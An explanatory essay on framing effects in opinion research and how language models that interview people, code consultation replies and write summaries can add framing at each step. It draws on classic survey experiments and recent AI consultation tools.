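# Framing effects when language models elicit and summarize public preferences

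## How language models collect and condense public opinion

Governments, companies and researchers learn what people want through surveys, interviews and open consultations, then condense the answers for decision-makers. In the past few years they have begun to hand parts of this work to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can ask the questions, sort the answers and write the report. Survey researchers have known for decades that the way a question presents an issue can change people's answers, even when the issue itself stays the same. They call this a framing effect. Language models create more opportunities for framing effects because they write new wording at several points between the question and the report.

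The convener is the body that runs a consultation and sets its terms, such as a ministry, a city council or a company. In elicitation, the convener asks people for their preferences and records them. Coding means sorting free-text answers into themes so that someone can count them. When software does this work, the platform developer builds the tool, and the model developer (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) trains the language model inside it.

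An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. A town council is thinking of closing its high street to cars. It asks residents for their views and gets 100 replies:

| Position | Main reason | Replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In favour | Safety | 30 |
| In favour | Cleaner air | 20 |
| Against | Lost trade | 25 |
| Against | Access for disabled people | 10 |
| Undecided | | 15 |

A councillor could read all of these in an evening, but national consultations can be far larger. The UK government runs around 600 a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (2025), a report by the Incubator for AI, the government team that builds AI tools for the civil service.

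### Four uses

In an AI interview, a model asks open questions by text or voice and follows up on the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for example, draws on interviews with 80,508 Claude users. On voting platforms such as Polis, participants write short statements and vote on one another's, and software looks for statements that people with different outlooks endorse.

Governments use models mainly to analyse consultation replies. The UK's tool for this, Consult, has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and the government plans to offer it to every central department from 2027. AI mediators take a group's written opinions and draft a common-ground statement, which is a text that members of the group are likely to endorse. The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine.

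These methods differ in what they count as representative. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, trace the differences back to the opinion poll, which rests on the assumption that a small random sample stands for the whole population. In Polis, a statement counts as representative if people who otherwise have little in common agree with it. Generative mediators rely on predictions of how much each participant would like a text produced after that participant wrote. Revel and Pénigaud object that designers seldom make such assumptions explicit.

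### Prompts, and why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting one small piece of text at a time. A prompt is the text someone gives it to work from. In a consultation tool, the prompt usually combines instructions with material, for example "list the themes in these replies" followed by the replies. Anthropic (2025) uses "system prompt" to mean overall instructions on how the model is to work.

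A prompt can determine most of a study's design. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Traceable by Design*, built a system that extracted topics from 4,322 submissions to a European Commission call for evidence on online consumer protection. They write that applying the system to a new consultation takes only a new dataset and an updated prompt. Whoever writes that prompt therefore makes choices that a research team would once have settled in meetings and recorded in a codebook.

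A language model can produce different text from the same prompt. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Temperature is a setting that adjusts these odds. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely piece, while higher values give the others more of a chance. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) distinguishes this deliberate randomness from randomness that comes from the computing system and persists even at temperature zero.

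Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, put identical prompts to a small OpenAI model twenty or thirty times each and counted any difference in wording, even a harmless paraphrase, as a distinct answer. The number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs at temperature 0 and 99% at 0.7. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) found that results were much more stable than wording. On a software-testing task, three runs of GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature, each succeeded about 96% of the time. A paraphrase is harmless in a software test if the test still works, but in a report on public opinion, changing "some residents worry" to "many residents object" may change the main finding.

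### Asking and answering

The convener first decides whether to ask at all. In September 2026 the UK government directed its ministers to stop holding consultations it considers unnecessary (Cabinet Office, *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery*, 2026). If the convener does ask, it picks the topic, the wording, any answer options, and the people it invites. The council in the example could ask "Should we close the high street to cars?" or "What should change about the high street?" Only the first question is likely to produce a tidy split of 50, 35 and 15.

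On a paper or web form, everyone sees the same words. An AI interviewer works from a guide written by the convener or a hired expert. *AInterviewer* (2026) describes this guide as setting the structure of the conversation and how far the model may adapt it to the respondent's earlier answers. In the study *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), a polling expert designed the interview and chose its topics. For each section, the chatbot received one specific opening question and only a general description of the topics to follow up, so it worded nearly every follow-up question (a "probe" in survey research) itself.

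*AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) shows how many different people shape an AI interview. The study paired an AI interview on migration with a standard questionnaire for 571 people in Germany. The researchers' prompt told the model to stay neutral, take no position and ask follow-ups that did not steer respondents. They set the temperature at 0.8 for typed interviews and 0.7 for spoken ones, so two people who gave the same answer could easily get differently worded follow-ups. In an early test, some respondents felt that the voice system interrupted them while they were still thinking, and the team changed its turn-taking settings. Those settings are a platform developer's decision, and they affect how much a hesitant person gets to say.

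OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before the fieldwork. With the new model, interviews lost focus and ran far too long because it asked too many follow-up questions. Wuttke and colleagues stayed with the older GPT-4o, for which they had tested their prompts. If a convener accepts model upgrades during a study, the interviewer's behavior may change even though the interview guide stays the same.

Participants also decide what to mention, how much to write and whether to finish. In the German study, the share who completed the interview varied between the voice, chat and free-choice versions. On some voting platforms, software supplies some of the answers. Remesh, a commercial service that the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, shows each participant only some of the statements and predicts how that person would have voted on the rest, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%, according to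 Revel and Pénigaud. Its developer chose to let these predictions replace the missing votes.

Before analysis starts, the convener also decides which responses count. In a 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping, the UK health department classified 77% of almost 120,000 responses as fraudulent bot responses and excluded them, as Bowthorpe reports in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (2026). Almost all the bot responses opposed restrictions on vapes. Removing them was surely reasonable, but it left fewer than 28,000 responses and must have changed the balance of opinion more than any later step could.

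### Coding the replies

Without AI, a team of officials typically reads a sample of the replies, agrees on a list of themes and then goes through the full set, noting which themes each reply mentions. Consult does this through a series of prompts. The public record of the tool, DSIT's *Consult* (DSIT is the UK's science and technology department), sets out the sequence as it stood in May 2025, when the model was GPT-4o:

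1. Expand the consultation question with background, typically from a summary of the consultation's aims.
2. Label each reply as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. Extract topics from batches of replies that share a label.
4. Merge topics that overlap.
5. Reword the topics so that they no longer lean for or against.
6. Match every reply to the topics it mentions.

The platform developer wrote all six instructions, and OpenAI trained the model that carries them out. The policy team running the consultation then reviews the list of themes and can add, edit or remove any of them before the matching begins. The convener also has a less obvious influence through the background information included in the first step. The developers added this information because consultations are full of jargon and acronyms, but it includes the convener's own account of its aims, which can affect how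 the model reads the replies.

Merging reasons into broader themes can change which theme leads, even when the residents' responses stay the same and each grouping is defensible. In the high-street example, safety leads lost trade by 30 mentions to 25 when the four reasons are kept separate. Combining lost trade and disabled access under "effects on shops and visitors" puts that theme ahead of safety, 35 to 30. Also combining safety and cleaner air under "health" puts health ahead, 50 to 35.

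Researchers face the same choice with real texts. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge used a script to send 63 United Nations policy documents to a GPT model, one at a time, and got 57 overlapping themes. They reduced these to nine using criteria they set themselves. Leam (2026) notes in *AI archetypes for policy analysis* that "whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist".

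The choice of model matters even when the prompt stays the same. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, using identical prompts and 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food stamps. On a sample of 150 comments, the models matched human labels of support or opposition 93 to 96% of the time. They differed widely on themes. The average number of themes ranged from 137 for one model to 237 for another, and all four placed a comment in the same group of themes only 1.4% of the time. Full agreement rose to 30% when the models used a ready-made list of 17 categories. The study covers one technical rule, and results may differ on livelier topics. If the pattern holds, the council can trust almost any current model with the 50–35–15 split, but should be much more careful with a model's summary of the reasons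 behind it.

The order in which people respond can also matter. The survey platform in *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) codes answers while people are still responding. Its model compares each new answer with the existing themes and adds a theme only for ideas they do not cover. The list of themes starts empty, so early respondents probably have a disproportionate influence on the themes used to sort later answers.

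The most extensive test of Consult covered a consultation on disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed the tool's matching of 87,738 responses to themes. The Incubator for AI found that reviewers left 73% of the tool's matches unchanged, while two reviewers looking at the same response chose identical themes 65% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the tool, because reviewers saw its answer before giving their own and may have let doubtful matches stand. It also tests the matching more than the list of themes. Reviewers marked 4.5% of responses as fitting no theme on the list, which suggests that the list had no large gap. In a Scottish test, however, the tool had difficulty identifying missing themes, according to the Incubator for AI's *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026). Reviewers in that test wanted a chance to influence the themes, but found the process for doing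 so slow and mentally demanding.

### The report and its reader

A model, an official or both then turn the counts into prose. The convener decides the text's length and audience, the prompt writer decides its content, and the model supplies the order, the emphasis and often the quotations. A summary of the high-street replies might open with the 50 people who want the closure or with the 10 who fear for disabled access, and be accurate either way. Beth Simone Noveck, who studies how governments use technology, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that each act of condensing determines what becomes visible and what an institution learns.

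Given the same 100 replies, an AI mediator might instead propose "Close the street at weekends, and keep access for deliveries and disabled drivers", a sentence that no resident wrote but many might accept. Developers choose whether a mediator looks for agreement. Revel and Pénigaud note that the developers of the Habermas Machine prompted it for consensus and could have prompted it for points of disagreement.

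Last, the decision-maker chooses how closely to check the report against the original replies. Consult's dashboard shows how often each theme occurs and lets officials open those replies, but how many they can read depends on the time available. Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements* credits Consult with helping to speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. The tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours verifying the results. If that figure is their total working time, they spent about a second and a half per response, so they must have checked a sample or the groupings rather than every reply in full.

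## What a framing effect is and what it acts on

The town council could describe its plan as closing the high street to cars or as opening it to pedestrians. If both phrases describe the same plan, support for it should be the same under either one. Economists and psychologists call this invariance. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, a review of the field, Druckman (2001) takes it to mean that preferences should not vary with arbitrary features of the wording, the setting or the method of asking. A framing effect is a failure of invariance in which two presentations with the same relevant content yield different distributions of answers.

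Researchers usually measure framing effects with a split-ballot experiment, a survey in which random halves of the sample get different versions of a question. If 60% of one half support the plan and 45% of the other half do, the estimated effect is 15 percentage points. In a small consultation, a difference that large could easily be due to chance. If the council splits its 100 replies into two groups of 50, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, compared with about 2 points for two groups of 1,000. A split ballot also measures only the net change, so shifts in opposite directions cancel out, and it can't identify which individuals would have answered differently.

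### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

In the best-known framing experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting an imaginary disease outbreak that was expected to kill 600 people in the United States. One group read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group read that 400 people would die under Program A, while Program B had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In both versions, Program A leaves 200 people alive for certain and Program B leaves 200 alive on average.

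In the first group, 72% chose Program A over the gamble, compared with only 22% in the second. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently under the other wording. The usual explanation is that people avoid risk when choosing between gains but take risks to avoid losses, and the wording determines whether they think of the outcome as lives saved or lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman found similar reversals in choices about money, both hypothetical and real.

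This is equivalence framing, in which two descriptions are worded differently but logically equivalent. The equivalence still depends on how people read the text. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200. The experiment is also a poor guide to the typical size of framing effects, because it produces one of the largest on record. Druckman cites a replication in which the effect appeared when researchers called the task a medical research problem and disappeared when they called it a statistical one.

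Emphasis framing draws attention to some considerations over others. People who read about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech tend to be more tolerant of it than people who read about it as a matter of public safety. Druckman argues that this does not violate invariance in the strict sense, since free speech and public safety are different considerations and a reasonable person could change their mind after thinking of the second. It still counts as framing in the wider sense common in survey research, because the rally itself is the same. Most of the framing in public consultations is probably of this kind, since conveners nearly always have to decide which reasons to mention and rarely have to choose between two logically identical sentences.

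### Other reasons why answers differ

Framing changes which of their beliefs people use to judge an issue, while persuasion changes the beliefs themselves. In Druckman's example of a new housing project, a speaker frames the issue by getting people to judge the project by its economic effects instead of its environmental ones, and persuades them by convincing them that the economic effects will be good.

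Actual survey questions often do both. Since 1984, the US General Social Survey has asked some respondents about spending on "halting the rising crime rate" and others about "law enforcement". In 1986, 66.8% of the first group and 52.9% of the second said the country was spending too little (Rasinski, *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*). But the first wording also includes the claim that crime is rising. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, found that the gap narrowed after 1994, following years of falling crime. One explanation Smith offers is that more people had realized the claim was wrong. If so, part of the earlier gap came from information or misinformation rather than from framing.

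Random error averages out in a large sample because it pushes answers in no consistent direction. A split ballot controls for biased sampling, which a larger sample would not fix. If shopkeepers are especially likely to reply to the council, they lower support in both random halves, and the difference between the halves still comes from the wording. The wish to please is harder to separate from the effect of the wording. A resident might privately oppose the closure but hesitate to say so when the question mentions child safety. The split ballot would show a shift whether the wording changed that resident's opinion or only what they were willing to admit. Telling the two apart requires another comparison, such as between answers given in private and answers given to an interviewer.

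### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey also contains a well-known wording experiment on public policy. It randomly assigns Americans to be asked whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". Rasinski reports that in 1985, 19.8% of those asked about welfare said too little, compared with 65.2% of those asked about assistance to the poor. Across 15 surveys from 1984 to 2004, with about 29,300 respondents in all, Smith found an average gap of 43.7 points, and the gap stayed between 38 and 47 points every year.

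This is a framing effect only if the two phrases refer to the same thing. Researchers use the term "programmatic equivalence assumption" for the belief that they do, as in the title of *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption In Question Wording Experiments*. Druckman doubts this assumption because "poor people" plausibly includes many who are not on welfare. Someone who wants more money for homeless shelters and less for cash benefits can give both answers without inconsistency.

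Evidence from other questions supports this doubt. In an earlier article, *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*, Smith compared how warmly Americans rated various groups on a 100-degree scale. They rated "people on welfare" 19.5 degrees colder than "poor people". Answers to the two spending questions also related differently to views on tax. In 1984, people who thought their taxes were too high were less likely than others to want more spending on welfare, but more likely to want more assistance to the poor. The welfare half of that pattern disappeared in 1985, though it appeared in most of the surveys Smith examined. Smith concluded that "welfare" brings waste and bureaucracy to mind in a way that "poor" does not. Racial attitudes, the other common explanation, correlated about equally with both questions, so they probably explain little of the gap.

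People's answers also depend heavily on which recipients they have in mind. In YouGov's *Government Welfare* (2024), a survey of 1,110 American adults, 45% said that immigrants get too much government support, but only 12% said so of homeless people. If "welfare" makes people think of one group and "the poor" of another, we would expect a large gap between answers to the two wordings. The political scientists Conover and Lowery describe a way to check this in *Pilot Study Questions on Welfare/poverty*. Their 1987 experiment asked about either "poor people" or "people on welfare", and asked respondents to estimate the size of the group. Very different estimates would suggest that respondents had different people in mind.

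Smaller wording changes in the General Social Survey show roughly how much answers shift when the subject stays the same. In 1984, 64.1% said too little was spent on "assistance to the poor" and 69.6% said so of "caring for the poor", a difference of 5.5 points. The word "assistance" does not seem to have much appeal of its own, since replacing "foreign aid" with "assistance to other countries" changed the average answer by less than a point. These small differences suggest that most of the 44-point gap comes from replacing the word "welfare" and its associations, and little from the tone of the sentence. The welfare experiment is therefore best read as comparing two overlapping subjects that also carry different associations, which makes it weak evidence that people contradict themselves about a single policy.

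It is still a serious problem for anyone reporting public opinion. Smith warned that a politician who saw only the welfare question might conclude that cuts would be popular, while an administrator who saw only the other question might see strong support for existing programmes. Agreeing on a single wording also doesn't ensure that everyone has the same policy in mind. *Does support for redistribution mean what we think it means* found that Americans asked about reducing inequality mostly think in abstract terms. When they do think of actual policies, they think of a higher minimum wage or more investment in education as readily as the measures researchers usually have in mind.

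### Two accounts of where answers come from

A widely used model, which the survey researcher Roger Tourangeau helped develop, divides answering a question into four stages. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) summarizes them as comprehension (working out what the question means), retrieval (recalling relevant information), judgement (weighing that information) and response (choosing one of the answers offered). Replacing "the poor" with "welfare" probably affects comprehension first. Emphasis frames mainly affect retrieval and judgement, while the wish to please affects the response stage.

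On the stored-attitude account, people already hold an opinion, and a good question retrieves it with some random error. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse raised a difficulty for this view, using surveys that had asked the same Americans the same questions several times between 1956 and 1960. On some issues, many people's answers changed as if at random. Converse concluded that much of the public had no real opinion on these issues, only what he called non-attitudes, and answered anyway.

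George Bishop and colleagues tested this in 1980 by asking people in the Cincinnati area about the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that does not exist. About a third gave an opinion on it when the question did not explicitly offer "don't know" as an option. These answers cannot have been stored attitudes towards the Act, though some may have been reasonable guesses, as when a person who distrusts the government assumes an unfamiliar law is bad.

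In 1992 John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed instead that most people carry a mixture of considerations about an issue, often conflicting ones. When asked a question, they draw on the few that come to mind and weigh them to reach an answer. The answer is real in that it comes from things the person believes, but it may be different tomorrow.

A simple example shows how a frame would work on this account. Suppose a resident has six thoughts about the high street, three in favour of closure and three against, and answers according to whichever comes to mind first. With neutral wording, each thought is equally likely, so the resident supports closure half the time. If the question mentions local shops, the thought about lost trade might become three times as likely as any other. The chance that the resident supports closure then falls from three in six to three in eight, although none of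 their beliefs have changed. A neighbour whose six thoughts all favour closure would support it with either wording. The same process explains why Converse found unstable answers, without assuming that people have no views, since the resident would often contradict themselves even if the council repeated the same question.

An AI interview gives people more time to recall considerations, so on the sampling account it could change the opinion they report afterwards. Austin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,243 Americans to surveys with and without an AI interviewer. Respondents who discussed immigration with the AI before rating a proposal to let undocumented immigrants stay legally were 0.35 points more favourable on a seven-point scale. Discussing tariffs first made no clear difference to ratings of tariffs, although on both topics people gave more reasons to the AI than to a fixed follow-up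 question. These results fit the sampling account if the additional reasons leaned one way on immigration and were balanced on tariffs, but the study did not establish this. Respondents who had the interview first were also told, in an introduction to the rating question, that they had now thought the issue through, so the interview was not the only difference between the groups.

There is some evidence that frames also act on judgement, by changing how much weight people give to considerations they already have in mind. Druckman gave student participants an article on a Klan rally that stressed either free speech or public safety, and attributed it either to the *New York Times* or to the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. With the *Times* label, tolerance on a seven-point scale averaged 4.22 for the free-speech version and 2.56 for the safety version. With the *Enquirer* label, the averages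 were nearly identical, at 3.29 and 3.35. If frames worked only by bringing ideas to mind, the source should not have mattered so much. However, the experiment had just 70 participants, and the difference between the two sources fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Who changes their answer, and by how much

If people store their attitudes, wording should mainly affect those who have no attitude on the question. Researchers have traditionally expected these to be the less educated and the less interested. *Gay marriage tends to be more popular than same sex marriage*, a study in the journal *Survey Practice*, similarly predicts larger effects among people who have not considered an issue. This account also limits how large a framing effect can be. If a third of the public has no attitude on a question, even a frame that changed all of their answers could shift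 the overall result by at most 33 points. For the 44-point welfare gap to be a pure framing effect, almost half of Americans would need to have no settled view on welfare. That assumption is unnecessary if "welfare" and "the poor" are different subjects, because people can have a stable attitude to each.

On the sampling account, framing most affects people with mixed feelings, whatever their education. Some of them may be well informed, because a frame can only bring to mind an argument they know or can easily grasp. Rasinski found one case that fits this well. When the General Social Survey replaced "assistance to big cities" with "solving the problems of big cities" in 1984, the share of people who wanted more spending rose from 17.9% to 51.0% among the college-educated and from 30.0% to 49.3% among those who had not finished high school. But in 1986 the change from "welfare" to "assistance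 to the poor" had a larger effect on high-school graduates than on the college-educated.

Other studies are just as divided. Druckman's review cites several in which frames had more effect on people with little political knowledge, but in one experiment on welfare, the effect was stronger among people who knew the arguments well. Education and knowledge therefore seem to be poor predictors of who will change their answer. Strong prior attitudes, personal involvement in the issue, and having to give reasons for a choice do seem to reduce equivalence framing effects.

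If the sampling account is right, a frame that brings the same considerations to mind each time should make answers more consistent. Zaller (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response*, tested this with data from a pilot survey and found only modest evidence for it. Different frames changed the level of support in two of the four issue areas. Using the same survey, Kinder and Nelson found that mentioning the rival arguments in a question helped people express an opinion but generally did not make those opinions more stable or extreme.

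### Competing frames and discussion

Most framing experiments show each person a single frame, but in politics people often hear both sides. Chong and Druckman argue in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) that single-frame experiments exaggerate how much framing matters in practice. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault tested the effect of hearing both sides in a national survey by asking about a rally by an extremist group. Some respondents read about free speech, others about the risk of violence, and others about both. Those who saw one frame tended to follow it. Among those who saw both, the framing effect disappeared and people returned to their general principles. For example, those who valued freedom over order supported the rally.

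Party labels can have a similar effect. Druckman repeated the disease problem with students who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and for some of them replaced "Program A" and "Program B" with the names of the two parties.

| Who backs the certain option | Chose it, "saved" wording | Chose it, "die" wording | Framing effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No party named | 68% | 24% | 44 points |
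| The student's own party | 74% | 59% | 15 points |
| The opposing party | 29% | 18% | 11 points |

The labels reduced the framing effect by about two-thirds or more. They may not have improved the decisions, since many students seem to have followed their party instead of the wording. Druckman acknowledges that the labels may replace one kind of outside influence with another.

Discussion can also reduce framing effects. In further experiments, published in 2004, Druckman showed some participants both versions of an equivalence problem and had others discuss it in small groups. The framing effect shrank, and often vanished, when people saw the opposite wording or talked to others who had seen it. It shrank less in groups where everyone had read the same version. The benefit may also depend on the topic. Vincent Price and Eun-Kyung Na found that people who had taken part in a deliberation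 forum in Philadelphia were less susceptible to framing on whether the mayor should control the schools, but not on whether to cut the city's wage tax.

Sniderman and Theriault's respondents saw both frames equally, which is uncommon outside an experiment. One side may have more money, more press coverage or a more familiar slogan. Even equal exposure would not guarantee balance, because in Chong and Druckman's 2007 experiments on urban growth and an extremist rally, the strength of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it. Competition changed the influence of framing but did not eliminate it, so a survey question that gives a strong argument for one side and a weak one for the other can still bias the answers.

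## Question wording, answer format and question order

Donald Rugg, an American opinion researcher, published one of the first experiments on question wording in 1941. One sample of Americans was asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and a comparable sample was asked the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Not allowing a speech amounts to forbidding it, so the experiment is close to pure equivalence framing. Yet 75% would "not allow" the speeches and only 54% would "forbid" them, according to CBS News. If the two samples held similar views, at least 21% of people would have said no to both questions.

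Rugg thought "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. In *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, the linguist Bregje Holleman later proposed instead that people hold the same attitude whichever verb they hear but translate it into an answer differently. Someone with mild doubts about the speeches might say no both to forbidding them, because a ban sounds harsh, and to allowing them, because permission sounds like approval. On this account, both questions are equally valid. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, note that each person has a true answer to a factual question, which researchers could in theory check. Opinion questions have no such answer, so the experiment can't show whether 54% or 75% is the right figure.

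In the 1970s far fewer Americans wanted to silence such speeches, but when the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment, the two verbs still gave results roughly 20 points apart (*Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, 1981). Later researchers tried the same verbs on other topics and found that the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, varied by question, so a pollster can't correct a "forbid" result by adding 20 points. The "welfare" experiment has given more consistent results. When Coppock and McClellan (2019) repeated it in 2016 with 1,811 people from an online panel, respondents again favored "assistance to the poor" much more than "welfare".

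### Agreement, "don't know" and the middle option

Consultations often ask people whether they agree with a proposal, but some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which survey researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. In 1974 Schuman and Presser found majority agreement with two opposite statements. In one group, 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and in another, 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame. A third group had to choose between the two, and 46% chose individuals.

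The usual explanation is that agreeing takes less effort than thinking of objections, and feels more polite. The General Social Survey ran a similar test in 1974, and answers changed when an agree-disagree item about women in politics was turned into a choice between alternatives. Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, found broadly the same effect when the survey repeated the test in 1982. The town council would probably get more support by asking "Do you agree that the high street should close to cars?" than by asking residents to choose between closing it and keeping it open.

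The other experiment Schuman and Scott followed up was about "don't know" answers. In 1974 the General Social Survey asked whether local courts were too harsh or not harsh enough with criminals. It also offered half of the respondents the option of saying they didn't know enough about the courts. That option raised the share without an opinion from about 7% to 29%, and the share who said the courts were not harsh enough fell from 78% to 60%. Among people who gave an opinion, though, the share who said this was nearly the same in both groups, at 84% and 85%.

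A middle option, such as "about right" or "keep things as they are", usually has a similar effect. Schuman and Presser found that offering one typically raised the share who chose it by 10 to 20 points, mostly without changing the balance between the two sides. In the high-street consultation, the claim that half of residents support closure therefore depends heavily on whether the form offered "not sure" as an answer, while the claim that supporters outnumber opponents by 50 to 35 probably depends on it much less.

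### The order of answers and questions

The order of the options also affects people's answers. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analysed 548 experiments that varied the order of two answers in Gallup telephone polls. Where order mattered, respondents mostly favoured the answer they heard last. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, an earlier version of the study, found that favouring the last answer was more common when a question encouraged people to wait for all the options before forming a judgement.

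With written lists, people tend to favour early options instead, probably because they read from the top and stop at an acceptable one. In 1984 the General Social Survey asked people to pick the three most desirable qualities in a child from a printed list of 13, and they chose a quality more often when it came early in the list. If AI interviews follow the same pattern, voice and chat interviewers that offer the same two options in the same order could push answers in opposite directions.

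The best-known experiment on question order is Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley's, published in 1950. Their 1948 survey asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it, and whether a Communist country like Russia should do the same for American reporters. Half the sample got the questions in one order and half in the other. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980.

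| Share who would let the reporters in | When asked first | When asked second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communist reporters in the US, 1948 | 36% | 73% |
| Communist reporters in the US, 1980 | 55% | 75% |
| American reporters in Russia, 1948 | 90% | 66% |
| American reporters in Russia, 1980 | 82% | 64% |

The standard explanation is a norm of even-handedness. People who have just said that Russia should admit American reporters find it hard to refuse Communist reporters the same right. People who are asked about Communist reporters first often refuse them, and then feel less entitled to demand access for American reporters.

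Question order can also widen the gap between answers to two related questions. Schuman and Presser asked in 1979 whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion. When this question came first, 61% said yes, compared with 48% when it followed a question about abortion in the case of a serious defect in the baby. One explanation is that people exclude the case they have just considered and take the general question to be about the remaining, less pressing cases. Another is contrast, since wanting no more children seems a weaker reason right after a medical one.

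Tobias Stark and colleagues tested both order effects on 25,640 people in the United States and 11 other countries, in *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020). Both effects replicated, and their size did not vary with education. The even-handedness effect was stronger in some national cultures than in others. The abortion effect appeared in some countries where it shouldn't have under the researchers' theory, which casts doubt on the subtraction and contrast explanations.

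These experiments are famous partly because their effects are large. Schuman and Presser did not think order effects were pervasive, and most neighbouring questions probably have little influence on each other. An effect of 10 to 20 points is a reasonable guess for a question with a known weakness, such as a loaded verb or a one-sided statement, but not for an arbitrary change of wording.

### Open questions and lists

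An open question lets people answer in their own words, while a closed question gives them a list of answers to choose from. In early 1977 Schuman and Presser asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, using an open question for some and a list for others. Crime was the answer of 16% of those asked the open question and 35% of those given the list. One likely reason is that people think of crime as a local problem until they see it on a list of national ones.

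The list also left out food and energy shortages, because the researchers had written it before an unusually cold winter caused fuel shortages. In the open group, 22% named food and energy shortages as the main problem. Hardly anyone in the group given the list did so, because people rarely volunteer an answer that isn't listed, even when they are allowed to.

In a 1987 article in *Science*, Schuman and Jacqueline Scott showed how strongly a list of answer options can affect responses. They picked four problems that people seldom mention, such as the quality of public schools. Only 2.4% of respondents who were asked an open question named any of the four. Another group saw a list of just those four, with an invitation to name a different problem if they preferred, and 60% chose one from the list.

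An open question measures what comes to mind and seems relevant, while a list measures which of its options people recognize as important. Not mentioning an issue in an open answer is therefore weak evidence that a person doesn't care about it, and choosing it from a list is weak evidence that they would ever have raised it themselves.

### When a language model asks

There is no reason to expect a fixed opening question to have a smaller framing effect when an AI interviewer asks it than when it appears on a paper form, since respondents react to the same words. The model can also add its own frame in what it says before and after the question. Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users, conducted over one week in December 2025, show both effects.

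Three participants published their transcripts, in *anthropic research subject #80,508*, *what the ai* and *Interview with Claude* (2025). All three interviews followed the same order. The model asked what the person had last used a chatbot for, then what they would choose if they could wave a magic wand and AI could help with anything in their life. Next it asked about a time when AI had felt like a step toward that vision, and then about ways of developing or deploying AI that would be "contrary to your vision or what you value". The wording of these main questions was nearly the same in each interview, but the lead-ins varied because the model usually summed up the previous answer first. It introduced the magic-wand question as "bigger picture" for two people and as "something more aspirational" for the third.

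In its report, Anthropic gives one of these questions as "Has AI ever taken a step towards that vision for you?" and says that 81% answered yes. In all three transcripts, the interviewer instead began "Can you tell me about a time", which assumes that there was one. Someone whose answer is "never" has to reject that premise, which is harder because people tend to go along with a question. Three self-selected transcripts can't show what every participant read, and Claude users may well have had plenty of good experiences. But if most participants got the same wording, 81% is probably too high as an answer to the published question.

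When a model rewords the main question more freely, its results can combine answers to different questions. Suppose that 60% of residents would support "opening the high street to pedestrians" and 45% would support "closing the high street to cars". A questionnaire with only the second wording gives 45%, and readers can see which words produced it. A model that switches between the two at random gives about 52%, which is not the result for either question. A model that adapts to each person might use the pedestrian wording with people who seem keen and the car wording with people who seem worried. Two neighbourhoods with identical views could then end up 15 points apart because of the wording. The transcripts would contain every version, but nobody would know the effect of each, and a table of results normally shows only one question.

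Translation can have the same result even when it is accurate. Schuman and Presser had found that Americans were more willing to allow a speech against religion when the question mentioned freedom. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the test with more than 23,000 people in 11 countries. Mentioning freedom still raised support in the United States and in four other countries where people value freedom especially highly, but not in the remaining six. Anthropic conducted its interviews in 70 languages and reports that 17% of Western European participants raised surveillance and privacy, compared with 7% in East Asia. Some of that difference may come from how the questions sounded in each language.

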